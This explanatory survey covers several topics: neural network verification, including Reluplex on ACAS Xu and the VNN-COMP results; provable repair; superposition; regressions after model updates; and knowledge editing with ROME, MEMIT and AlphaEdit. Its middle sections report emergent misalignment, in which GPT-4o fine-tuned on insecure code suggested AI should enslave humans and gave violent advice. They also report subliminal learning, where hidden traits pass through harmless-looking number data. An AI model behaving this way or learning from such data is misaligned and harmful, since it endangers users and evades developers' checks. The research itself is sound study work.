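A verifier can also split on whether each relu unit is on, and outputs its sum, or off, and outputs 0. Once it fixes every unit as on or off, the network becomes a linear formula, and x − x cancels to exactly 0. A network with n units has up to 2ⁿ combinations, so the lender's 50 units could have more than 10¹⁵. But bounds show that many units are always on or always off, so the verifier doesn't need to split on them. The unit in the sensor example is always on because its sum never falls below 1.2.

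### Collision warnings for aircraft

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applied verification to an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's engineers had been using a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which they feared was too big for certified aircraft hardware. They tried replacing it with 45 neural networks that together needed less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU units. Its inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and it scores five possible instructions: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

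Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues point out that these could not exclude faults between the tested points. Their verifier, Reluplex, checked ten properties, including these:

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| With another aircraft directly ahead, the network never gives "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Proved for all 42 networks checked, in both versions |
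| With a distant and much slower aircraft, the score for "clear of conflict" stays on the right side of a threshold | Proved for 41 networks; no answer in time for 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated instruction | Proved for 1 network; counterexamples for 35 |
| With a large vertical separation, the network never advises a strong turn | No answer in time for the one network checked |
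| With a large vertical separation after a "weak left", the network gives only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | Counterexample for the one network checked |

The 35 counterexamples turned out to be acceptable behaviour, so the mistake was in the property. The networks strongly favour repeating their previous instruction, so they can rate "clear of conflict" worst when that instruction was to turn. The counterexample in the last row was a real fault, a disagreement with the lookup table that had also appeared in simulations. The researchers expected retraining to address it.

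For one situation, Reluplex also proved that changing the inputs by up to 0.025, in the network's input units, could not alter the instruction. It found a change of at most 0.05 that did.

These proofs concern the networks' advice. They don't show that an aircraft following it will avoid a collision, which also depends on how both aircraft move. Reluplex was also slow, taking about 110 hours of computing for the 41 proofs in the second row.

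### What current verifiers can do

Researchers compare verifiers every year at VNN-COMP, an international competition. Each question consists of a network, an input region, a condition and a time limit. The 2025 winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 2,575 questions in the main track, about 95% of the total (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). α,β-CROWN combines splitting with bounds written as formulas in the inputs rather than as plain ranges, and it runs on graphics processors.

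Three verifiers solved all 186 questions about ACAS Xu, with less than two minutes for each. These included the questions that Reluplex had failed to answer in time. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* (2026) is a worked example that engineers can try in the company's commercial software.

Results on other networks varied. "Solved" in this table means that α,β-CROWN found either a proof or a counterexample.

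| Network | Weights | Property | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision warnings (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Right kind of instruction in a given situation | 186 of 186 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | Stable, plausible estimates that move in the right direction | 62 of 62 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Same class for reworded sentences | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Image classifiers with 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | Same class after slight changes to pixels | 129 of 200 |
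| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same class after slight changes to pixels | 125 of 200 |
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | Same class after changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 of 18 |

The 95% somewhat overstates what verifiers can do, because the tiny sentence classifiers supplied 40% of the main track's questions. Without them, the winner's share is 92%. Teams also vote on which sets of questions enter the main track. But the designers of the transformer questions had removed the easiest ones, so 125 of 200 understates what verifiers can do with such networks. The table also shows that the number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty. The type of network and the size of the input region also matter.

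Solving a question can show that the network lacks the desired property. For the sentence classifiers, α,β-CROWN found 433 proofs and 647 counterexamples, so most of the desired properties were false.

Verifiers can also be wrong. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a verifier's claimed proof is harder to check. On the classifiers with 100 classes, a verifier called NNV reported 190 proofs. When the organisers accepted counterexamples that missed the required threshold by up to a millionth, 19 of those proofs counted as wrong. They tried this tolerance because computers round numbers differently, so a counterexample found on one machine sometimes failed on another. In the report on the next competition, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), proofs that other software can check are still listed as a longer-term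 goal.

### Guarantees built in before training

Developers can sometimes design a model to have a property regardless of what it learns. The lender wanted a guarantee that a higher income, with all other facts equal, never turns an approval into a refusal. Its network is guaranteed to behave this way if, in each unit, the weight w on income and the weight v on the unit's activation don't have opposite signs. More income raises the activation and therefore the score when both weights are positive, and when both are negative it lowers the activation, so v subtracts less from the score.

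To keep a model's output from falling as income rises, training software can reset an income weight to zero whenever an adjustment gives it the wrong sign. In a GAM, the developer only has to require that the income curve never falls. The same kind of constraint can guarantee that a medical model's predicted risk never falls as age rises. However, the constrained model can no longer learn a real exception to the rule.

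A constraint that the score never falls as income rises, all other facts equal, may not cover an actual rise in an applicant's income. If the lender's data also include repayments as a share of income, a higher income lowers that share too. The lender then needs a second constraint, that the score never rises as the share rises.

A constraint on the direction of a feature's effect also does not determine its size. Developers of the pneumonia model could have required that asthma never lower the predicted risk, but training would probably have set asthma's contribution to about zero, which is still too low.

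If nobody built in the constraint, a verifier can look for violations afterwards by comparing the outputs for two inputs. The 2025 competition included problems of this kind for networks that estimate the size of database query results, and α,β-CROWN solved all of them.

### The smallest repair to one layer

A counterexample shows that a network needs correcting, but not how to correct it. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) gives a method that finds the smallest change to one layer's weights that makes the network meet a specification, or proves that no change to that layer can.

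Changing a weight normally alters how much the active units contribute, and it may also switch other units on or off, which makes the result hard to calculate. Sotoudeh and Thakur separate these effects by running two copies of the network. The original copy determines which units are on, and the edited copy calculates the output with those units. For any input, the output then changes in proportion to the edit, so finding the smallest edit becomes a linear program, which means minimising a total subject to a list of linear inequalities. Standard software solves such problems efficiently.

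Their example is a network with one input. It outputs −0.5 for the input 0.5, where the developer wants a value between −1 and −0.8, and −1 for the input 1.5, where the developer wants a value between −0.2 and 0. If p, q and r are the changes to three numbers in one layer, the new outputs are:

output for 0.5 = −0.5 − 0.5p

output for 1.5 = −1 − 1.5p + 1.5q + r

The first requirement means that p must be at least 0.6. With p = 0.6, the second output would fall to −1.9, so q and r together have to raise it by at least 1.7. A unit of q raises it by 1.5, which is more than a unit of r does. The smallest total change is therefore p = 0.6, q ≈ 1.13 and r = 0, which gives outputs of −0.8 and −0.2.

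The method can also repair infinitely many inputs at once. A ReLU network is linear within each of many small regions, so if the corners of a region meet the specification, every input in the region does too. But finding these regions is practical only when the inputs lie along a line or on a flat, two-dimensional slice.

### What the repairs did to other behaviour

Sotoudeh and Thakur compared their method with fine-tuning on three networks. The last two columns show how much accuracy each network lost on inputs unlike the repaired ones.

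| Network | What they repaired | Lost with provable repair | Lost with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo classifier, 727,626 weights | 752 misleading photos, of which it had got 18.6% right | 5.3 points | 13.4 or 15.4 points, depending on settings |
| Reader of handwritten digits, 88,010 weights | 100 digits, each with every amount of fog from none to a set level | 2.4 or 5.9 points, depending on the layer | 3.2 or 31.4 points, depending on settings |
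| One ACAS Xu network, 13,350 weights | Ten two-dimensional slices of the "weak left" property | None | 11.9 points |

Every provable repair in the table met its specification. The losses in the first two rows show that making the smallest change to the weights doesn't minimise the change in behaviour. Even when repaired at the most favourable layer, the photo classifier gave about 26 fewer correct answers on roughly 500 ordinary photos. For two of the ten layers, the software proved that no repair existed, and for another it ran out of time.

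Fine-tuning sometimes did better than provable repair on similar new cases. With the better settings, it raised accuracy on other foggy digits by 60 percentage points, compared with 43 or 46 for provable repair. The two methods lowered accuracy on clear digits by about the same amount. The clearest advantages of provable repair are that it comes with a guarantee and doesn't require a search for good training settings.

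Reluplex had found the real fault in the aircraft network. After the repair, the network gave the right instruction in 5,176 of 5,466 other situations where it had previously broken the property, but it still broke the property in the remaining 290. It also remained correct in all of a separate set of 5,466 situations that it had handled correctly before. The proof covered only the ten slices of the five-dimensional region that the property concerns.

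If a developer includes cases in the specification and requires them to stay the same, the repair is certain to leave them unchanged. Everything outside the specification still needs testing.

### Why language models are out of reach

Size is one obstacle. The largest network in the 2025 competition had 138 million weights, but even the fairly small language models that Jung and colleagues edited have six to eight billion. Language models are also transformers, a type of network that multiplies activations by one another, which makes tight bounds harder to calculate. Faster computers and better methods may reduce both problems.

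The lack of a specification is harder to overcome. An engineer can define "directly ahead" with a few numbers and choose among five instructions, but nobody has a comparable definition of all requests for dangerous help, or of all replies that provide it. A list of forbidden words would miss most of these requests and replies. Another model could classify the replies, but a proof would then show only that this model classifies them as safe, not that they are safe.

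A small change to the input is hard to define for text. Changing one letter may reverse a sentence's meaning, as when "now" becomes "not", while a complete rewording may preserve it.

The sentence classifiers in the competition partly get around this problem. A language model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network classifies the list, for example as a question about whether the user is talking to a robot. The designers reworded each sentence in several ways and defined a box containing the resulting lists. Verifiers had to prove that the small network gives the same class throughout the box. Kaulen and colleagues report the designers' suggestion that such networks could screen inputs to a larger model.

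Such a proof covers the small network's decision, not the larger model's reply. A new rewording may fall outside the box, and some points inside it may not correspond to any sentence. The 2026 competition widely adopted a new format for more complex properties, but people still have to express them mathematically.

An organisation that deploys a language model can still guarantee some limits by writing them into the software around it. If the bank's payment program refuses every transfer above 1,000 dollars unless the customer confirms it, nothing the assistant writes can override that rule, as long as the program is correct and the assistant has no other way to move money.

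## Why does changing one behaviour change others?

After even the smallest repair, Sotoudeh and Thakur's photo classifier gave fewer correct answers on ordinary photos. Some such side effects come from how a network stores what it has learned, and others come from the training process or from the people and programs that rely on the old version.

### More features than dimensions

A language model uses many of the same weights whether a text is about tax law or French grammar. It distinguishes subjects using features, the patterns of activations that sparse autoencoders try to isolate. We can picture each feature as a direction in a layer's space of activations. A layer with 1,000 units has 1,000 dimensions, so at most 1,000 directions can all be at right angles to one another. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that when a network represents more features than that,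 some of their directions have to overlap, which researchers call superposition.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that tiny networks can represent more features than they have dimensions. One network had to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were often present together, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was usually absent, it kept all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon.

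*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) writes this kind of network as two steps:

x = Wf, then f′ = relu(Wᵀx + b)

Here f lists the strengths of the five features, x is the pair of activations that represents them, and f′ is the recovered list. The columns of W are the five features' directions. If each has length 1 and they point to the corners of a regular pentagon, a feature overlaps with its two neighbours by 0.31 (the cosine of 72°) and with the other two by −0.81.

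When only one feature is present, with a strength of 1, the readings before the correction b are 1 for that feature, 0.31 for each neighbour and −0.81 for the others. Setting b to −0.31 brings all the false readings to 0 and reduces the true one to 0.69. But if two features that are not neighbours are present together, they largely cancel each other, and the only nonzero reading is for the feature between them, which is absent. The arrangement works as long as such features are rarely present together.

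*Spectral Superposition* (2026) points out that when features overlap by sharing dimensions, modifying one inevitably disturbs the others. The paper distinguishes incidental overlap from structural overlap, which reflects real relationships in the data. In its example, a network stores "rock", "paper", "scissors", "heads" and "tails" in three dimensions. The first three features share some of the dimensions and the last two share the rest, so changing "rock" would disturb "paper" and "scissors" but not "heads" or "tails".

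If large networks are organised in the same way, editing a fact about Mexico's president is more likely to disturb other facts about Mexican politics than the fact that Paris is France's capital, so testers should check Mexican politics first. However, the clearest demonstrations of this organisation come from toy models. *Toy Models of Superposition* only hypothesises that full-sized networks roughly imitate much larger networks whose features don't interfere.

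### Systems that have adapted to the old model

Features can also affect one another through training. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) summarize their experience at Google as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If engineers add or remove one input, or if its typical values shift, retraining may change the weights on all the others. Changing the learning settings or the choice of training data may have the same effect.

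Editing a model can also cause problems in other software that uses its output. Suppose the lender's network overstates risk and predicts a 15% chance of default for applicants whose true risk is 10%. A manager who wants to refuse all applicants whose true risk is above 10% has learned from experience to set the cut-off at 15%. If engineers correct the network without telling her, the same cut-off accepts applicants with a true risk of up to 15%, and the lender loses more money even though the predictions are better.

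Sculley and colleagues describe a version that is harder to fix, called a correction cascade. A second team needs predictions for a slightly different problem, so it trains a small model to adjust the first model's output. A third team may then adjust the second team's. Improving the first model can make the later ones worse, and eventually nobody may be able to improve any single part without harming the overall result. A model's owners may also not know about everyone who uses its output, for instance because some users' software reads predictions from a log file. Engineers can give such users a frozen copy of the old model, but the copy goes out of date.

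Sculley and colleagues don't report how often this happens, but *RAGFlip* (2026) measured it for one common arrangement, in which a search program finds passages and a language model answers questions from them. The researchers replaced an old keyword-based search method with each of three newer ones. They looked at 6,484 questions for which the old method had found useful material in its first ten results. Each newer method missed it for 125 to 156 of these questions.

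Most of those misses did no harm, because the language model had been answering wrongly anyway. Where it had been right, it now nearly always failed, in 24 of 24 cases with one search method, 33 of 35 with another and 19 of 20 with the last. These new failures made up 0.3% to 0.5% of all questions. Changing a component can therefore do less damage than "changes everything" suggests.

Prompts can also become tailored to an old model, because people reword them until they work. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested language models that judge whether a search result is relevant, replacing each model with a newer version but keeping the prompt the same. Qwen 3, an open-weight model from Alibaba, got 22.6% of the judgements wrong that Qwen 2.5 had got right. For Google's Gemini Flash, the figure between versions 2.5 and 3.5 was 4.8% with a simple prompt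 and 11.5% with one that included a detailed marking scheme.

Reworking prompts takes time. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that Tursio, a software company, needed a couple of months for its first move to a new model. The company cut this to a couple of weeks by testing its prompts, rewriting the ones that failed and testing again.

### The same score with different mistakes

A single accuracy figure hides most of these changes. Suppose an old model answers 900 of 1,000 test questions correctly and a new one answers 920. The new version may have fixed 20 mistakes and broken nothing, or it may have fixed 80 and broken 60. Each answer that went from right to wrong is a negative flip. Researchers divide the number of negative flips by different totals, so rates from different papers are often not comparable:

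| | 20 fixed, none broken | 80 fixed, 60 broken |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, old and new | 900 and 920 | 900 and 920 |
| Negative flips as a share of all 1,000 questions | 0% | 6% |
| As a share of the old model's 900 right answers | 0% | 6.7% |
| As a share of the new model's 80 errors | 0% | 75% |

*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) measures negative flips as a share of all cases. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) measures them as a share of the new model's errors and calls this negative flip impact. It is the proportion of the new model's mistakes that the old model would not have made.

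Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers with the same design and training images, which differed only in their random starting weights. Both were right 78.3% of the time, yet they disagreed on 10.4% of the images. If half of those disagreements went each way, replacing one with the other would cause negative flips, where a right answer becomes wrong, on 5.2% of images without improving accuracy. Even replacing AlexNet, an early and much weaker network, with one of these produced negative flips on about 3% of images.

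For language models, Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, measured flips as a share of the old model's right answers. Their results for Qwen2.5, released in September 2024, and Qwen3, released in April 2025, vary greatly between tests:

| Test | Change in accuracy, percentage points | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, multiple-choice questions on many subjects | +2.1 | 365 of 1,245 (29.3%) |
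| GSM8K, school mathematics | +3.1 | 31 of 1,196 (2.6%) |
| MATH, harder mathematics | +7.5 | 180 of 3,437 (5.2%) |
| HumanEval, programming | +1.2 | 15 of 125 (12.0%) |
| MBPP, programming | +2.8 | 40 of 296 (13.5%) |

The 29.3% needs qualification. The models had to choose an option on MMLU-Pro without writing out any reasoning, and Qwen2.5 was right on only about 41% of the questions. Some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses, since answers the old model had little confidence in were much more likely to flip. Lucky guesses don't explain the programming results, where the old model's confidence was much less useful for predicting which answers would break. The models were also small, with seven to nine billion weights.

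Language models often choose their words partly at random, so one wrong answer may be due to chance. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) separates reliable changes from this noise in commercial models, where customers have to switch versions when vendors retire old ones. It found both reliable improvements and reliable losses in all nine combinations of update and test. Up to 8.3% of the items became reliably worse where the total score rose, and up to 10.7% became reliably better where it fell. The results also depend on the scoring method, since part of the latest update's apparent decline at following instructions disappeared when a looser scorer replaced one that required exact compliance.

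### A better model and a worse team

People who work with a model learn where it makes mistakes, and an update can make that knowledge outdated. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) showed that an update can make a model more accurate but worsen the results that the person and model achieve together.

The example of 80 fixed and 60 broken answers, with some invented details added, shows how this happens. A doctor uses the old model on 1,000 patients, 200 of them over 80 years old. All 100 of the model's mistakes are about those 200 patients. She has noticed this, so she judges them herself, getting 190 right, and accepts the model's answers for the other 800. In total, 800 + 190 = 990 cases are judged correctly.

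The update fixes 80 of the model's mistakes about patients over 80 and introduces 60 about younger ones, so the model is now right in 920 cases instead of 900. But the doctor still checks the oldest patients and trusts the model on the rest. Together they get only 930 cases right, 190 among the oldest patients and 740 among the others. She can adapt once she discovers the new pattern of mistakes, but she may discover it through mistakes about real patients.

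Bansal and colleagues found that ordinary retraining on three high-stakes classification tasks did not produce updates compatible with what users had learned about the old model. They propose penalising new errors during retraining, which lets a developer choose how much accuracy to give up for compatibility. Yan and colleagues tried a related method that trains the new network to stay close to the old one's outputs, especially where the old one was right. Between two training runs of the same image classifier, the method cut negative flips (images the old network got right and the new one gets wrong) from 6.4% of all images to 2.4%, while the new network's error rate stayed at about 30%. Both methods need access to training, so an organisation that can use a model only through an API can't apply them.

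### When the data leave the choice open

Two training runs can produce models that make different mistakes because the data don't determine a single model. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it could return many models that do about equally well on held-out data. They compare this to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations.

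Suppose the lender trains a simple weighted sum, and the past borrowers who had a savings account were exactly those who applied at a branch. Let w₁ be the weight on having an account and w₂ the weight on applying at a branch. If the two together should add 1 to the score, any weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 fit the data equally well.

| w₁ (savings account) | w₂ (branch) | Added for every past borrower with an account | Added for a new online applicant with an account |
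|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Held-out records contain the same coincidence, so all three models get the same test score. Because the two facts always agree, each training step changes both weights by the same amount, and the difference between the weights stays at its random starting value. The lender would find out which model it has only after opening a website.

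The pneumonia model's fault came from its data. Asthmatics survived more often in the records, so any accurate model would have learned the pattern, and retraining from a different starting point would have reproduced it. D'Amour and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a model for diagnosing skin lesions relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. These faults differ from those caused by underspecification, where models with the same score go wrong in different ways.

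To test for this, the researchers trained models several times, changing only arbitrary details such as the random starting point. They then ran stress tests, such as comparing subgroups, altering the inputs and using data collected in a different way. In image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records, models that were equally good on ordinary held-out data differed on the stress tests.

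A model's test score therefore doesn't determine how it makes decisions, and full retraining can change behaviour that nobody meant to touch. D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing explicitly for every behaviour that matters and restricting training to models that behave as required. Their results suggest that such restrictions need not reduce accuracy on ordinary test data. The lender's requirement that a higher income never lowers an applicant's score is one example.

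### A narrow lesson with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour on subjects absent from the training examples. Jan Betley and colleagues reported the best-known case in a 2025 preprint and in *Nature* in January 2026. According to the publisher's summary, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 invented coding tasks whose answers contained security vulnerabilities. The original model rarely wrote insecure code, but the fine-tuned one did more than 80% of the time.

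The researchers also asked both versions a set of questions unrelated to code. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original never did. When asked for its philosophical thoughts, the fine-tuned model suggested that artificial intelligence should enslave humans, and it sometimes gave violent advice on other questions. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

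*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts two controls that help narrow down the cause. The effect didn't appear after fine-tuning on secure code, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to produce it. It also didn't appear when the examples contained insecure code but presented it as educational. The situation in which the model gives the bad code seems to matter, particularly whether the recipient wanted it.

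This fits an explanation based on a shared persona. During pre-training, a language model learns to imitate many kinds of writer, including malicious ones. Someone who slips vulnerabilities into another person's program is likely to be malicious in other ways, but a teacher who supplies them for a lesson is not. Training on examples of secretly inserted vulnerabilities may therefore strengthen a general pattern of malicious writing, which then affects answers on other subjects.

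In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers used a sparse autoencoder to identify features of GPT-4o that became more active after such fine-tuning. One of them corresponded to a toxic persona. Strengthening it made the model's answers more misaligned and suppressing it made them less so, which is good evidence that the feature contributes to the misalignment. This doesn't explain why training strengthens a general persona instead of teaching the model only to write insecure code. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) argue that the general solution is more efficient and more stable, so training tends to reach it first. The Nature summary still describes how the behaviour spreads as unclear.

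### How robust is emergent misalignment?

Other researchers have reproduced the effect, but its size depends on the model and the details of the experiment. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) cites earlier work on the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families in which insecure code caused the effect only in versions specialised for programming.

The measured rate also depends on how researchers define a misaligned answer. Usually another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) counts an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, which excludes gibberish. Some answers that meet both thresholds may still show only what the model was trained to do. For example, a model fine-tuned on risky financial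 advice may well give such advice when asked how to make a quick buck. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* therefore also checks that the answer is outside the subject of the training data.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that a single rate measures the overall size of the change fairly well but doesn't show what has changed. Two models with similar rates can misbehave in quite different ways, and one behaviour can shift a lot even when the rate is low. If the rate falls after a repair, a developer can't conclude that every bad behaviour has become rarer.

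*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) provides the most serious qualification. It also reports misalignment from narrow fine-tuning, but small changes to the training data strongly affected the result. At first, a handful of good examples seemed to undo the damage almost immediately. Much of this apparent recovery depended on the length of the answers in the training data. After evening out the lengths while keeping the meaning, the researchers could push the model back and forth between good and bad behaviour repeatedly. They also found only limited evidence for a stable internal sign of the change, which fits poorly with the persona explanation.

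The problem remains for someone who wants to make a narrow change. If anything, an effect that depends on the length of the answers is harder to foresee than one that depends on their content.

### Training data that look harmless

A careful developer reading the training data would notice insecure code, but would find no sign of what the model picks up in subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. They instructed one model, the teacher, to be obsessed with something such as cats, and had it continue lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned another model, the student, on those numbers. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) recounts that the student sometimes acquired the teacher's obsession, in one case beginning an answer with "Purrfect!", although the data never mentioned the obsession.

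Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and showed it in a small Qwen model. It did not appear when the teacher and student came from different base models, which suggests that the numbers carry a trace of the teacher's weights rather than a message that any model could decode.

The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones fixed. If that is right, changing the training method could prevent the effect. But the paper's explanation is based on open-weight models, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

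### Which side effects can people foresee?

Correlations are the easiest to check in advance. The lender can calculate from its own records which facts go together, and so which weights are likely to shift if it removes one. In principle, a developer can also calculate the overlap between two features from the angle between their directions. In a large network, however, the developer first needs to know those directions, and sparse autoencoders find only some of them. These calculations show where side effects are possible, but developers still have to test whether they matter.

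With underspecification, a developer can foresee that retrained models will differ but not how. The lender can train its small network 20 times from different starting points and look for applicants on whom the versions disagree. The training takes a few hours at most. If the versions disagree about online applicants, the records don't determine how to treat them. Nobody can afford to train a leading language model 20 times for this purpose.

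Sheng and Lu tried to predict individual negative flips from measurements of the old and new models, such as the new model's confidence and how far its probabilities had moved from the old model's. No measurement worked best for every task and update. On MMLU-Pro, the new model's low confidence predicted flips well (an AUC of 0.82 to 0.85) among questions the old model had answered correctly, but a deploying organisation usually doesn't know which questions those are. Across all questions, the AUC fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, not much better than guessing.

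Sheng and Lu also tested a remedy, sending the 10% of questions with the highest predicted risk back to the old model. In one of three trials, this raised accuracy by 1.8 percentage points, on a test with only 164 programming problems. In the other two, it made no difference or slightly reduced accuracy, because the old model got some questions wrong that the new one would have answered correctly. They chose the measurements after seeing the results, so the remedy would probably do less well in a real deployment.

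Researchers found emergent misalignment only by experiment. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner et al., 2025) reports that experts surveyed before the result was published found it highly unexpected. Developers can now test for it after any fine-tuning run by asking the model questions unrelated to the training data, but those questions cover only the kinds of misbehaviour that someone thought to include.

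## Can a single fact or rule be rewritten in a network's weights?

Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples can alter a model's answers on subjects that don't appear in the examples. With knowledge editing, researchers try to change less, ideally a single fact such as who is president of Mexico. In many of these methods, called locate-then-edit, they look for the part of the network that recalls the fact and change the weights there.

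### Finding where a model recalls a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, searched for this part with a technique called causal tracing. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes each token through a stack of layers. Every layer has an attention module, which copies information between tokens, and a feed-forward module, which works on one token at a time. The researchers ran the model three times on sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should complete with "Seattle":

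1. In the clean run, they recorded all the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the tokens of "Space Needle" as they entered the network, so the model would probably get the answer wrong.
3. In the restoration run, they added the noise again, put back the clean activations of one token at one layer, and let the calculation continue from there.

If this restores much of the probability of "Seattle", the restored activations carry information that the model needs to recall the fact. Meng and colleagues repeated this for different tokens and layers on 1,000 statements, using GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the last token of the subject's name at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At that token, the feed-forward modules accounted for up to 6.6 points and the attention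 modules for only 1.6.

The researchers concluded that feed-forward modules in the middle layers probably work like a lookup table. They receive activations that represent a subject and output what the model has memorised about it. Attention modules in later layers then copy this information to the end of the sentence, where the model produces its answer.

### Writing a new entry

The last step in a feed-forward module multiplies a list of activations k by a matrix of weights W. In the lookup picture, k is the key, which represents the subject, and the result v = Wk is the value, which represents the information retrieved. Editing a fact requires a new matrix W′ that gives a different value for this key and changes little else.

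Meng and colleagues' method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), first calculates the key by running the model on 50 short random texts that end with the subject's name and averaging the activations. It then searches for a value that, when substituted for the module's output, makes the model give the new answer. A penalty in this search discourages changes to how the model completes "The Space Needle is a", so that the edit changes the model's answer about where the tower is, but not about what it is.

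The software then changes the weights. In its plainest form, the update is:

W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Here v is the new value, and v − Wk is the difference between it and the old one. Multiplying by kᵀ makes the change affect other keys in proportion to their dot product with k. Dividing by kᵀk scales the change so that k itself maps exactly to v.

Suppose each key and value has only two numbers, and let W be the identity matrix, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), which returns every key unchanged. The subject's key is (1, 0), and its new value should be (1, 1). The gap between the new value and the current output is (0, 1), and kᵀk is 1, so the update adds 1 to the first number of the second row. W′ therefore has rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), and it returns (1, 1) for the edited key.

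The key (0, 1) keeps its value of (0, 1) because it does not overlap with the edited key. The key (0.8, 0.6) does overlap, so its value changes from (0.8, 0.6) to (0.8, 1.4). If that key represents another person, the edit has changed the information the model retrieves about them. Such overlaps are likely in a large network because of superposition.

ROME limits this damage by taking into account which keys are common. From a sample of Wikipedia text, the software calculates a covariance matrix C, the sum of kkᵀ over all the keys in the sample, and uses it in the update:

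W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Of all the changes that give the edited key exactly its new value, the formula gives the one with the smallest total squared effect on the sampled keys. Suppose the sample contains (0.8, 0.6) 25 times and (0, 1) three times. The second row of W′ is then (1, 0) instead of (1, 1). The common key's output now changes by 0.2 instead of 0.8, but the rare key's output, which the plain update did not change, changes by 1. The total squared effect falls from 25 × 0.64 = 16 to 25 × 0.04 + 3 × 1 = 4.

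Two edits about the same subject are especially likely to interfere because they use nearly the same key. If a second edit gives the key (1, 0) the value (3, 0), it overwrites the earlier value (1, 1). The second edit preserves the first fact only if the new value encodes both facts, which the formula doesn't require.

The same idea works for images. In 2021, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues rewrote rules in image classifiers, using visual concepts instead of names as the keys. For example, they made a layer treat snow like road so that the classifier would better recognise vehicles on snow. This edit changes a rule rather than a fact because it applies to many kinds of vehicle.

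### Does the location matter?

In ROME's first tests, on 10,000 facts edited separately, GPT-2 XL gave the intended answer 99.8% of the time, up from 22.2% before editing. Meng and colleagues took this as support for their account of where the model stores facts.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) undermined that inference by showing that causal tracing is a poor guide to where an edit will work. The layer where restoring activations best recovers a fact is often not the layer where editing that fact works best. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the edited layer stored the original fact, because the new weights may override information from elsewhere.

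Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact. If so, it is less surprising that edits work in several layers, but then tracing an individual fact does little to help someone edit it.

### Many facts at once

ROME writes one fact into one layer. Its successor, MEMIT, calculates the changes for hundreds or thousands of facts together and spreads them over several layers. It computes the weights that come closest overall to giving every new key its new value while keeping the existing values of the old keys.

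AlphaEdit, published in 2025, adds a stricter protection. It confines each change to directions that a sample of preserved knowledge does not use, so the values for that knowledge should stay the same. In the two-number example, protecting the key (0.8, 0.6) completely means that the second row of W′ has to be (1, −0.33):

| Key | Value before | Plain update | With covariance | Confined to unused directions |
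|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited subject | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (0.8, 0.6), a common key | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 1.4) | (0.8, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.6) |
| (0, 1), a rare key | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, −0.33) |

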